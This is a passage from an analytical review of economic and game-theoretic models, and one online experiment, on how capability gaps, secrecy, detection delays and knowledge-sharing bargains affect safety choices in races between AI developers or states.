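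Tan explicitly assumes that once a race is under way, each player must take its rival's acceleration as given. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins. Waiting also makes the technology safer in Tan's model, but a player cannot benefit from this if it expects its rival to deploy immediately.

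Tan also considers players who believe that their systems are not equally safe. A player that considers its own system safer than its rival's will deploy earlier, and the worse the possible disaster, the earlier it deploys. In the example, if it believes the rival's system has only a 75% chance of being safe, its threshold for *V* falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it believed the chance was 85%, it would wait longer, until *V* reached 18.75.

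The two models also differ on long leads. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring shows a rival to be a long way from deployment, the leader can stop worrying about preemption and deploy only when the expected payoff is positive. A long lead then restores caution, as in the baseline result, because Tan's leader hurries for fear of losing everything to a rival that moves first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader does not have this fear at any distance and races to keep the profits that come from being ahead.

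### Whether a rival answers restraint with restraint

Part of Tan's cancellation also holds in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A follower behind a racing leader cannot affect the frontier, so it faces the same danger whatever it does, and its best choice is full speed. The leader, however, can lower the risk by slowing, at least until the follower catches up. Its choice depends mainly on what happens after that.

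In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is 0.1 ahead. If the follower will not slow down after drawing level, racing throughout is worth 0.345 to the leader, while slowing until the follower catches up and then racing again is worth 0.340. If the follower will also slow down, slowing is worth 0.370. The gap, the technology and the danger are the same in both cases, so a short lead makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

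A leader may not know whether the follower will race or pace once it draws level. Suppose the leader slows down, finds out then, and returns to racing if the follower races. Slowing is better than racing forever only if the leader is confident enough that the follower will pace. The following probabilities show how confident it must be. They extend the example and are not in the paper.

| Lead | Probability of restraint needed |
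|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.293 | 100% |

A leader that is barely ahead can risk pacing without knowing whether the follower will pace after catching up, because it loses little before it finds out. A leader far ahead needs to be nearly certain that the follower will pace, and past the cutoff even a guarantee is not enough. Tan's assumption corresponds to a zero probability that the follower will pace, in which case the leader in this example races whatever its lead.

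Fudenberg and Koh point out that a disaster would end both firms' profits, so a firm that pauses can count to some extent on its rival's wish to survive. They use this to calculate a minimum payoff for each firm in every equilibrium, and from that an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The argument holds only if the threshold moves faster than half of the firms' top speed and the firms discount the future fairly heavily.

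Real developers do sometimes slow down on their own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

How rivals would respond to such a step also depends on the prize they are competing for. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. In the main scenario, all three spend 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% figure from a published scenario rather than estimating it.

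In Gan's model, if one company cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if a common rule binds all three. Each company chooses a constant share for the whole period, so none can promise to slow down later in return for restraint now, and the rivals' partial cuts are not a reward for the first company's.

Gan finds that rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize for commercial leadership is large compared with what each company would keep without it, and by speeding up if the prize is smaller. With three companies, the response changes direction when the prize is three times what each would keep. The main scenario uses exactly that ratio, so rivals do not react to a very small cut, although they slow down after a large one.

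Gan also considers what would happen if no company could have a lead. If every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all advance together, and each would choose the pace that is best for the group. Level firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium are in a similar position, but here no company has to trust the others to slow down, because none could get ahead by racing. Gan cautions that in practice companies publish after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start, and that they keep some research private.

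## What changes when rivals cannot see the size of the gap

In most of the races discussed so far, each player knows how far ahead or behind it is. Real developers often have to guess. A company may not know how capable its rival's best system is, whether the rival is speeding up, or whether the rival would ever stop. Each kind of ignorance changes the effect of a gap differently. They are all distinct from luck, because two companies could know everything about each other and still be unable to predict which will make the next breakthrough.

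### How much a lead counts

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck and ignorance into one model. Two states each choose a safety level once, with the same payoffs as in the one-shot model. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but higher performance now only makes winning more likely. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

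1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 62% if it is 5 and 73% if it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The atomic bomb project shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the American government could accurately forecast the remaining time, and it spent heavily to build the bomb first.

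Suppose first that both states can see the gap. The next table applies the model at an enmity of 0.5. The first column of risks repeats the baseline result, and the other two columns are not in the paper.

| Gap | Risk if the better performer always wins | Risk at *m* = 10 | Risk at *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 58% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 6% |
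| 0.5 | 0% | 15% | 5% |

Luck makes a close race much safer, because giving up some safety then improves a state's chance of winning only slightly. When the states are far apart, a little luck makes the race more dangerous. The leader can no longer count on winning, so it takes fewer precautions, and the laggard, which takes fewer still, sometimes wins. With more luck, giving up safety helps so little that both states are careful at every gap. A wider gap is still safer in all three columns, but luck reduces the benefit. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.25 lowers risk by 50 percentage points in the first column, 14 in the second and 7 in the third.

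The one-shot model has several equilibria at each gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that adding any amount of luck leaves only one, which approaches the baseline result as the amount of luck shrinks to zero.

### When the rival's level is secret

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are public, races in which each state knows only its own capability, and races in which neither state knows even its own. In all three, both states know the range of possible capabilities, and every value in that range is equally likely.

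If each state knows only its own capability, the gap cannot influence anyone's choices. When the better performer always wins, a state with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The more capable state still wins, so the risk depends on how capable the leader is, not on how far ahead it is. In the next table, the leader has a capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.9.

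| Laggard's capability | Gap | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 47% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 47% | 0% |

A leader gets no safety from an advantage it cannot see. Disclosing the gap leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they are close. In this example, disclosure reduces the risk if the gap is above about 0.47 and increases it otherwise.

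Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the paper's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is riskier than private information if *m* is above 6 and less risky if it is below 6. When *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

The order reverses because luck affects the two situations differently. As a race becomes less decisive and luck matters more, weak and reckless states win more often, which adds risk, but cutting corners also achieves less, which reduces risk. In a decisive race, states that can see they are level sacrifice almost all their safety for a guaranteed win, so they become much more careful when a win is no longer guaranteed. A state that cannot see the gap does not know whether the race is close, so it changes its behaviour less.

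Whether public information is riskier also depends on the range of capabilities. When the better performer always wins, the paper's safety formulas give a risk of about 49% for the illustration above, with either public or private information. If capabilities range up to 2 instead, the risk is 38% when they are public and 30% when they are private. If they range only up to 1, public information is slightly safer. The formulas imply that public information is riskier once the range exceeds 1.44, although Emery-Xu and colleagues also state a stricter condition that puts the threshold at about 2.8.

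Risk is lowest when states do not know even their own capability. In the same illustration, with no luck involved, each state then chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. A state that might be strong has more to lose by cutting safety than one that knows it is weak and would rarely win anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this is never riskier than when each state knows its own capability, though they doubt that any real state knows so little about itself.

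These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, the 20% figure rises to 56%. Part of the benefit of each state's caution then goes to its rival, so both take less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk is higher in all three situations when the loser contributes more to it.

Cold War races illustrate the effects of disclosure. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of a small gap. The United States hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December 1957 and succeeding the next month.

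The missile case fits the model poorly. The United States was mistaken about who was ahead, whereas states in the model are uncertain but not systematically wrong. Building more missiles also differs from taking fewer precautions with each one. The case better supports the idea that a laggard may not give up just because its rival claims a large lead.

### When a rival can speed up in secret

Two companies may know each other's past capabilities and still not know what the other is doing now. Fudenberg and Koh study this in an extension of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can pace themselves along a rising safety threshold. Each firm now deploys an advance only after a fixed lag *L*. Until then, the advance earns nothing, poses no danger, and cannot be seen by the rival.

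Suppose both firms are pacing at speed *g*, and one secretly switches to full speed:

1. For a period *L*, the rival sees only what the firm achieved before the switch, so it continues to pace.
2. When the first sign of racing appears, the firm's internal capability is already ahead by *L*(1 − *g*).
3. The rival retaliates by racing too. Both firms now move at full speed, so the gap never closes.

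With a lag of 0.4 and a threshold that moves at half speed, the firm gains a permanent lead of 0.2. Once its rival retaliates, the firm earns less than it would have if the rival had kept pacing, but the retaliation comes too late to take away the lead.

Whether firms can still restrain themselves depends on how the hazard compares with the two cutoffs from the main pacing model, in which α and β measure how strongly a firm's profit responds to its own capability and to its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh prove the following:

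- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. They would both rather race, even with no secrets.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high but the actual hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)α, pacing lasts only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, *L*\*. Each firm paces until it sees its rival racing, and then races forever.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing is possible at every lag. Racing is so dangerous that it does not pay even against a rival that never retaliates, so secrecy no longer matters.

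The critical lag is the one at which secret racing and pacing are worth the same. Take the numbers of the earlier pacing example, with a hazard of 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. Pacing from a level start is again worth 0.4. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.389 if the lag is 0.4 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61. The same calculation gives these limits for other hazards:

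| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing lasts | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

In the main pacing model, whether a leader slows down depends on the existing gap. Here the firms start even, and the important gap is the one either could open before the other reacts. Two companies with equal products on the market may therefore be unable to trust each other, even if neither has a secret lead yet.

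The example also suggests that short lags do limited harm. If one unit of time is again ten years, a six-month lag is 0.05. That lag prevents pacing only if the hazard is between 0.5 and about 0.56, where firms barely prefer pacing to racing. But the conversion is rough, and a lead of a few months could be worth far more in a market where profits respond more strongly to capability.

In the extension, both firms racing from level positions is an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that slows down while its rival races does not reduce the danger. Removing the lag therefore does not guarantee restraint, and neither does a high hazard.

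Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An evaluator from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, could work inside a company and report on its models before deployment. Hidden leads are already a practical concern, since Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees at both companies fear their unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

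### When a rival may not notice that a firm has stopped

Secrecy can also hide a rival's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops can never restart. Disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both have stopped, they keep their profits without further risk.

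If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling. The ceiling is the first point at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival had just stopped at the same level, because the extra profit from continuing no longer justifies the danger. A firm at the ceiling knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and immediately stop too, so it has no reason to go further.

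There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a growing market according to their relative capabilities. With a moderately competitive market and a steadily rising hazard, the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling is about 3.5.

A visible gap makes this race safer. If one firm in the example stopped at 2, the other would stop at about 2.8, well short of the ceiling, because a firm that is already ahead has less market share left to gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it. A race that ends with a gap therefore ends at a less dangerous level of technology than the ceiling.

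Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls further behind and remains exposed to the danger the rival is creating. The longer the average delay, the larger the gap the firm must expect to accept to end the race.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a constant hazard of 1, so a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. The discount rate is 0.1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. In multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74.

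If the average delay is longer than 15 units, neither firm gains by stopping alone, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. At a delay of 15, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing the stop before a disaster. Racing is an equilibrium only when detection is this slow, because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race that even a small chance of a joint stop makes stopping alone worthwhile. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist at longer delays, but the firms may not choose one of them.

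At shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. They may still go past the ceiling, since each would prefer the other to stop first, which would let it gain a little ground before responding. When detection is fast, this gain is small relative to the danger of waiting, so Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

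### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would respond sensibly to the news. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. If a firm stops while facing such a rival, it keeps falling behind until the disaster. They define trust as the probability that the rival is rational.

Rational firms can end the race in two ways. They can both stop at once without waiting for news, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out. Faster detection has opposite effects on these two arrangements.

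The next table shows what four choices are worth to a rational firm in the same example, with a trust level of about 8%. "Stop together" and "wait for news" assume that a rational rival stops immediately, while "stop first" assumes that it stops only when it hears the news.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for news | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
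| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 3.3, stopping together is an equilibrium. A firm could keep racing until it had checked that its rival had stopped, but the danger of racing for that long outweighs the benefit. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither firm would stop first.

Shortening the detection delay to 1 removes the only safe outcome, because waiting becomes better than stopping. A firm that waits free-rides on the other, leaving it to take the risk of stopping beside a rival that never will. Both rational firms reason this way, so neither stops and no news ever arrives. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

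With a delay of 0.33, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is better than racing. One firm can then stop immediately while the other waits for the news. In this example, early stopping disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 and returns below about 0.56.

The recovery is incomplete. Even when detection is fast enough that a firm benefits from stopping first, Fudenberg and Koh can put only an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever. At this level of trust, the limit is 66% for a detection delay of 0.33 and still 30% if detection is instant.

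Transparency did not have this drawback in the model with deployment lags, because each firm was watching for signs that the other was racing. Seeing those signs earlier let it retaliate earlier, which made cheating less attractive. In the present model, each firm is watching for signs of restraint, and seeing them earlier means it loses less by waiting for the other firm to show restraint first.

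Greater trust can persuade a firm to stop first even when somewhat faster detection would not. At a delay of 1, a firm would be willing to stop first if it saw more than about an 11% chance that its rival was rational; the table uses 8%. This threshold is low because a joint stop in the example is worth more than eight times as much as a race. If racing were more profitable or less dangerous, a firm would need much more confidence that its rival was rational before accepting a gap that might never close.

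## Bargains that hold only for some sizes of gap

A leader can also offer to share some of its discoveries if a laggard stops its own research. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this bargain in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries without nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology. In the paper, the bargain can fail because the gap is too small or too large.

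### The race and the deal

In each period, two states decide whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with a fixed probability, so the state behind can catch up by luck. Any new discovery by the state in front may be the milestone, a technology that transforms the contest. Nobody knows how many discoveries away it is. The first state to reach it gains a fixed amount in every later period, the other state loses a fixed amount, and the race ends.

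Earlier discoveries are useful too, and each is worth *b* per period. The leader gets all of *b* while only it has the discovery, and each state gets *b*/2 once both have it.

Research can also cause a failure, such as an accident with a newly deployed system. A failure harms both states equally but does not end the race. Let *f* be the expected harm to each state per period from one state's research. Knowledge the leader shares carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it.

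Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant, but it shares nothing when it reaches the milestone. If the laggard does research or the leader fails to share when required, both race from then on. This threat depends on past behaviour, so it would not be possible if both were restricted to Markov strategies.

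The bargain must require the laggard to stop, because sharing alone can encourage research. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) finds that the option to license technology encourages research when two firms have similar costs and discourages it when their costs are far apart.

### Too close to accept, too far ahead to offer

In Stafford and Trager's main illustration, each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each new discovery by the leading state has a 10% chance of being the milestone. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. The near-term benefit *b* is 0.9, the expected harm *f* is 0.25, and each state values next period's payoffs at 95% of this period's.

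The paper reports that the deal holds only at a gap of two discoveries. The next table, calculated from the model's rules, gives the same result. The leader's gain is measured just after it makes a discovery, when it is most tempted not to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
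| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | Race |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Deal |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | Race |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.2 | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind won't give up its chance of winning in exchange for shared knowledge, because that chance is too good. At a gap of three, the laggard would accept this bargain, but the leader would probably win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. The bargain is therefore possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

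The deal makes the race safer by stopping one state's research. If each state's research has a 5% chance per period of causing a failure, a race that starts at a gap of two has about 2.4 failures on average before the milestone. The deal reduces that to 1.25.

The model has no investment in safety, so the states cannot choose how carefully to do research. Stafford and Trager expect a deal to reduce the pressure to cut corners as well, but they do not model this. Their result is therefore only about when rivals can avoid a race.

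### When only one limit applies

Whether a very large gap prevents a race depends on the near-term benefit. Two conditions matter, worked out here for the same illustration.

1. Would a distant laggard do research without a deal? It has almost no chance of reaching the milestone first, but a discovery would still bring it *b*/2 in every later period, which is worth 19 × *b*/2 today. With a 40% chance of success, research pays if 0.4 × 19 × *b*/2 is more than 1 + *f*, which means *b* is above about 0.33.
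2. If so, would a distant leader share? Withholding one discovery keeps the laggard one step further back, which is worth *b*/2 per period to the leader for the rest of the race. But it also restarts the laggard's research, which costs the leader *f* per period. The leader therefore shares if *b*/2 is less than *f*, which means *b* is below 0.5.

If either condition keeps the laggard out, a large enough gap prevents a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and prove that it holds exactly when the near-term benefit is at or below a threshold, which is 0.5 in this example. Above the threshold, a large gap always leads to a race.

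| Near-term benefit *b* | Gaps at which the states avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | All sufficiently large gaps, even without sharing |
| 0.4 | 2 or more |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 1.1 | None |

The stakes of the milestone matter as well. With *b* at 0.9, changing only the cost of losing gives these results:

| Cost of losing, per period | Laggard accepts at gaps of | Leader shares at gaps of | Deal holds at gaps of |
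|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | None | None |
| 2 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 or more | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 2 or more | 1 to 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 10 | 3 or more | 1 to 4 | 3 or 4 |

Higher stakes can make a deal possible because the leader has more to fear from a race. They also make the laggard less willing to give up, so a deal works only at larger gaps. For example, a deal works at a gap of two when the penalty for losing is 4, but that gap is too small when the penalty is 10.

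When the penalty for losing is 2, only the upper limit on the gap applies, so the deal works even at the smallest possible gap. Stafford and Trager warn that such cases may arise only because their model counts knowledge in whole steps. If knowledge were continuous, a laggard might always refuse the deal when it was almost level with the leader.

They find that both limits apply if discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be the milestone, the stakes are high and the near-term benefit is in a middle range. This result rests partly on numerical calculations rather than a complete proof.

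The leader is the obstacle to a bargain at large gaps because the laggard has been offered something worth having. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states can pause but share nothing, and the laggard is the obstacle. With a winner-takes-all prize and the model's lower level of uncertainty, two equally capable states will each pause if the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At a gap of 0.1, this threshold falls to 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the laggard. Because a mutual pause needs both states to agree, a wider gap makes it harder to sustain.

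### Why cash can fail where sharing works

A leader could simply pay the laggard not to do research. But the laggard would then learn nothing while the leader advanced, so the gap would grow. Stafford and Trager show how this can make the agreement unravel:

1. At some gap, the laggard would be too far behind to resume racing, so the leader could stop paying.
2. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume racing shortly before the gap became that large.
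3. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier.
4. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, until neither state has a reason to make the agreement.

A single large payment does not help, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the gap constant. The laggard can still resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

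Cash payments work in some cases where sharing doesn't. Sharing works and cash fails when discoveries are frequent but the milestone is probably far away, because the laggard can predict fairly well when payments would stop, while a sharing deal would last a long time.

Concessions can also last if the recipient's threat persists. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models countries that offer concessions to stop a rival from building nuclear weapons. When neither the cost of building nor the threat of preventive war would deter the rival, such deals hold because the rival would start building if the concessions ended.

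### Deals with imperfect monitoring

Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. The laggard cannot use its own discoveries openly without revealing that it has cheated, and a failure would expose the cheating. In some cases the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. But if the milestone is probably far away, or failures are likely or very harmful, the laggard does better by complying, even though nobody is checking.

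In another extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can work, but the gap now changes with the leader's luck. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses even though neither side has broken it.

Each extension removes monitoring for one side only. Neither tests a deal in which both could cheat unseen.

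### Nuclear bargains

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main historical case in *The IAEA Solution*. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else, and several could have built weapons within a few years. The two superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

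Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. Some countries were close enough to a bomb to make the superpowers offer something, but most were far enough away to accept it. The case fits imperfectly because the superpowers already had the weapons, and some historians doubt that the treaty was meant as a trade of this kind. Some studies also find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

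Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds a similar middle range of capability in South Korea, Japan and North Korea. A country gained the most from threatening to build a bomb when it could produce the nuclear material for one. With less capability, its threat was weak, and with more, it struggled to convince the United States that it would stop.

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, find the opposite pattern. In their theory and in the historical record, deals come early in a weapons programme or when it seems close to success, but not in between. A country that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one. Late deals are made under the threat of immediate military conflict, which Stafford and Trager's model does not include. If a leader can use force, being close to success may therefore make a laggard easier to bargain with.

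### How much time a lead gives

Even if a deal keeps the capability gap constant, the time the leader has to respond to cheating may change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the capability gap from two measures of a lead in time. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the laggard's current capability. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop before the laggard caught up.

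In Gan's main example, the laggard is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the laggard's progress comes from the spread of the leader's discoveries, and this source runs out as the gap closes. A laggard that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

If both countries agree to pause, the gap stays the same. But computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme advances faster the later it starts. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

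Inspectors must therefore find cheating sooner as the pause goes on. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, and a country gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. Keeping the chance that high costs more as the catch-up time falls. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what the countries gain by not racing. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, and they are not estimates.

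An agreement of this kind needs a minimum lead, which depends on how the laggard's computing power compares with the leader's. If the laggard learns nothing from the leader, a pause is possible only with a lead of at least 11.6 months when the two have equal computing power, 7.3 months when the laggard has half as much as the leader, and 4.9 months when it has a quarter as much.

When countries are level, a cheater has no catching up to do, because a secret advance immediately puts it ahead. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan measures that lead by the progress a full-speed programme would make in a given number of months from the start of the pause. If six months' progress is decisive, no agreement is possible. If 12 months' progress is needed, an agreement can last 12.4 months, and if 18 months' progress is needed, it can last 22.8 months.

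The main example assumes that being overtaken is itself a serious loss. Yet if the laggard cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the pause ends to restart, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first. The shrinking catch-up time matters only if a country can exploit a temporary lead.

A wider lead gives more time to respond, but it could also make the laggard more likely to cheat. A leader further ahead might expect to win more of the eventual control over AI if the race resumed. The laggard would then gain less from complying, because its payoff from the agreement depends on its expected share. In the main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months when the leader's share is 50%, 10.8 months at 55%, and 2.9 months at 60%. Gan acknowledges that the two effects of a wider lead would oppose each other and that the model does not link them.

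The same equations indicate how much the link could matter. If a laggard has half the leader's computing power, relies on its own research and is 12 months behind, an agreement with equal shares can last about 6.4 months. Widening the lag to 18 months extends this to 10.8 months if the shares stay equal. But if the wider lead also raises the leader's share to 55%, the agreement lasts only 5.2 months, less than with the smaller lead.

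## What experiments show about race position and risk-taking

The models above assume that players work out their best choices. People may not, so researchers have also studied what people do when they are ahead or behind. The closest test is an online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

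### A race with a private risk

Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units of money in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

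A player who won after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none, and a setback never harmed the rival.

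The game is based on a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). When the final prize far outweighs earnings along the way and cutting corners makes a player 1.5 times as fast, corner-cutting spreads in the model unless the risk of a setback exceeds about 78%. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore predicted, before collecting data, that people would choose Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

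Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The finding about race position in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns without a prediction fixed in advance and so is more likely to find ones that are due to chance.

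### Leaders were more careful only in some situations

Fernández Domingos and Han estimated how the chance of choosing Unsafe changed with a player's lead, controlling for both players' choices in the previous round. The next table converts their estimates into probabilities for a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level. The last three rows add up several published estimates, and the paper does not test these sums separately.

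| Previous round | Estimated effect of each step ahead (log-odds) | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

A lead made players more careful if both had just chosen Safe. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). The researchers' preplanned method gives a similar estimate, −0.286, which is also not significant (*p* = 0.064).

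A lead did not clearly reduce risk-taking among players who had just chosen Unsafe. Having made that choice shifted the estimated effect of a lead by +0.466 (*p* = 0.011), enough to turn it from negative to positive. In a simpler analysis that assumes a lead has the same effect in all four situations, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not significant.

The effect of race position on risk-taking is hard to isolate because choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

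A gap of that size could arise even if players ignored their position. Suppose one player always has a 70% chance of choosing Unsafe and the other always has a 40% chance. If one of them is ahead after the first round, it is the player with the 70% chance 78% of the time. In the second round, leaders would then choose Unsafe 63% of the time and laggards 47%.

This effect makes leads look more dangerous than they are, so a lead may encourage more caution than the estimates suggest. Controlling for first-round choices removes some of the difference between bold and careful players, and it moves the estimate toward more caution, from −0.238 to −0.296. To measure properly how a lead affects risk-taking, researchers would need to assign leads at random.

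### Why laggards in this game had little to fear

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that laggards took risks because they feared falling behind. But the rules also gave laggards a simpler reason, since a player certain to lose could earn 1.4 extra units in every remaining round by choosing Unsafe, with no risk of a setback.

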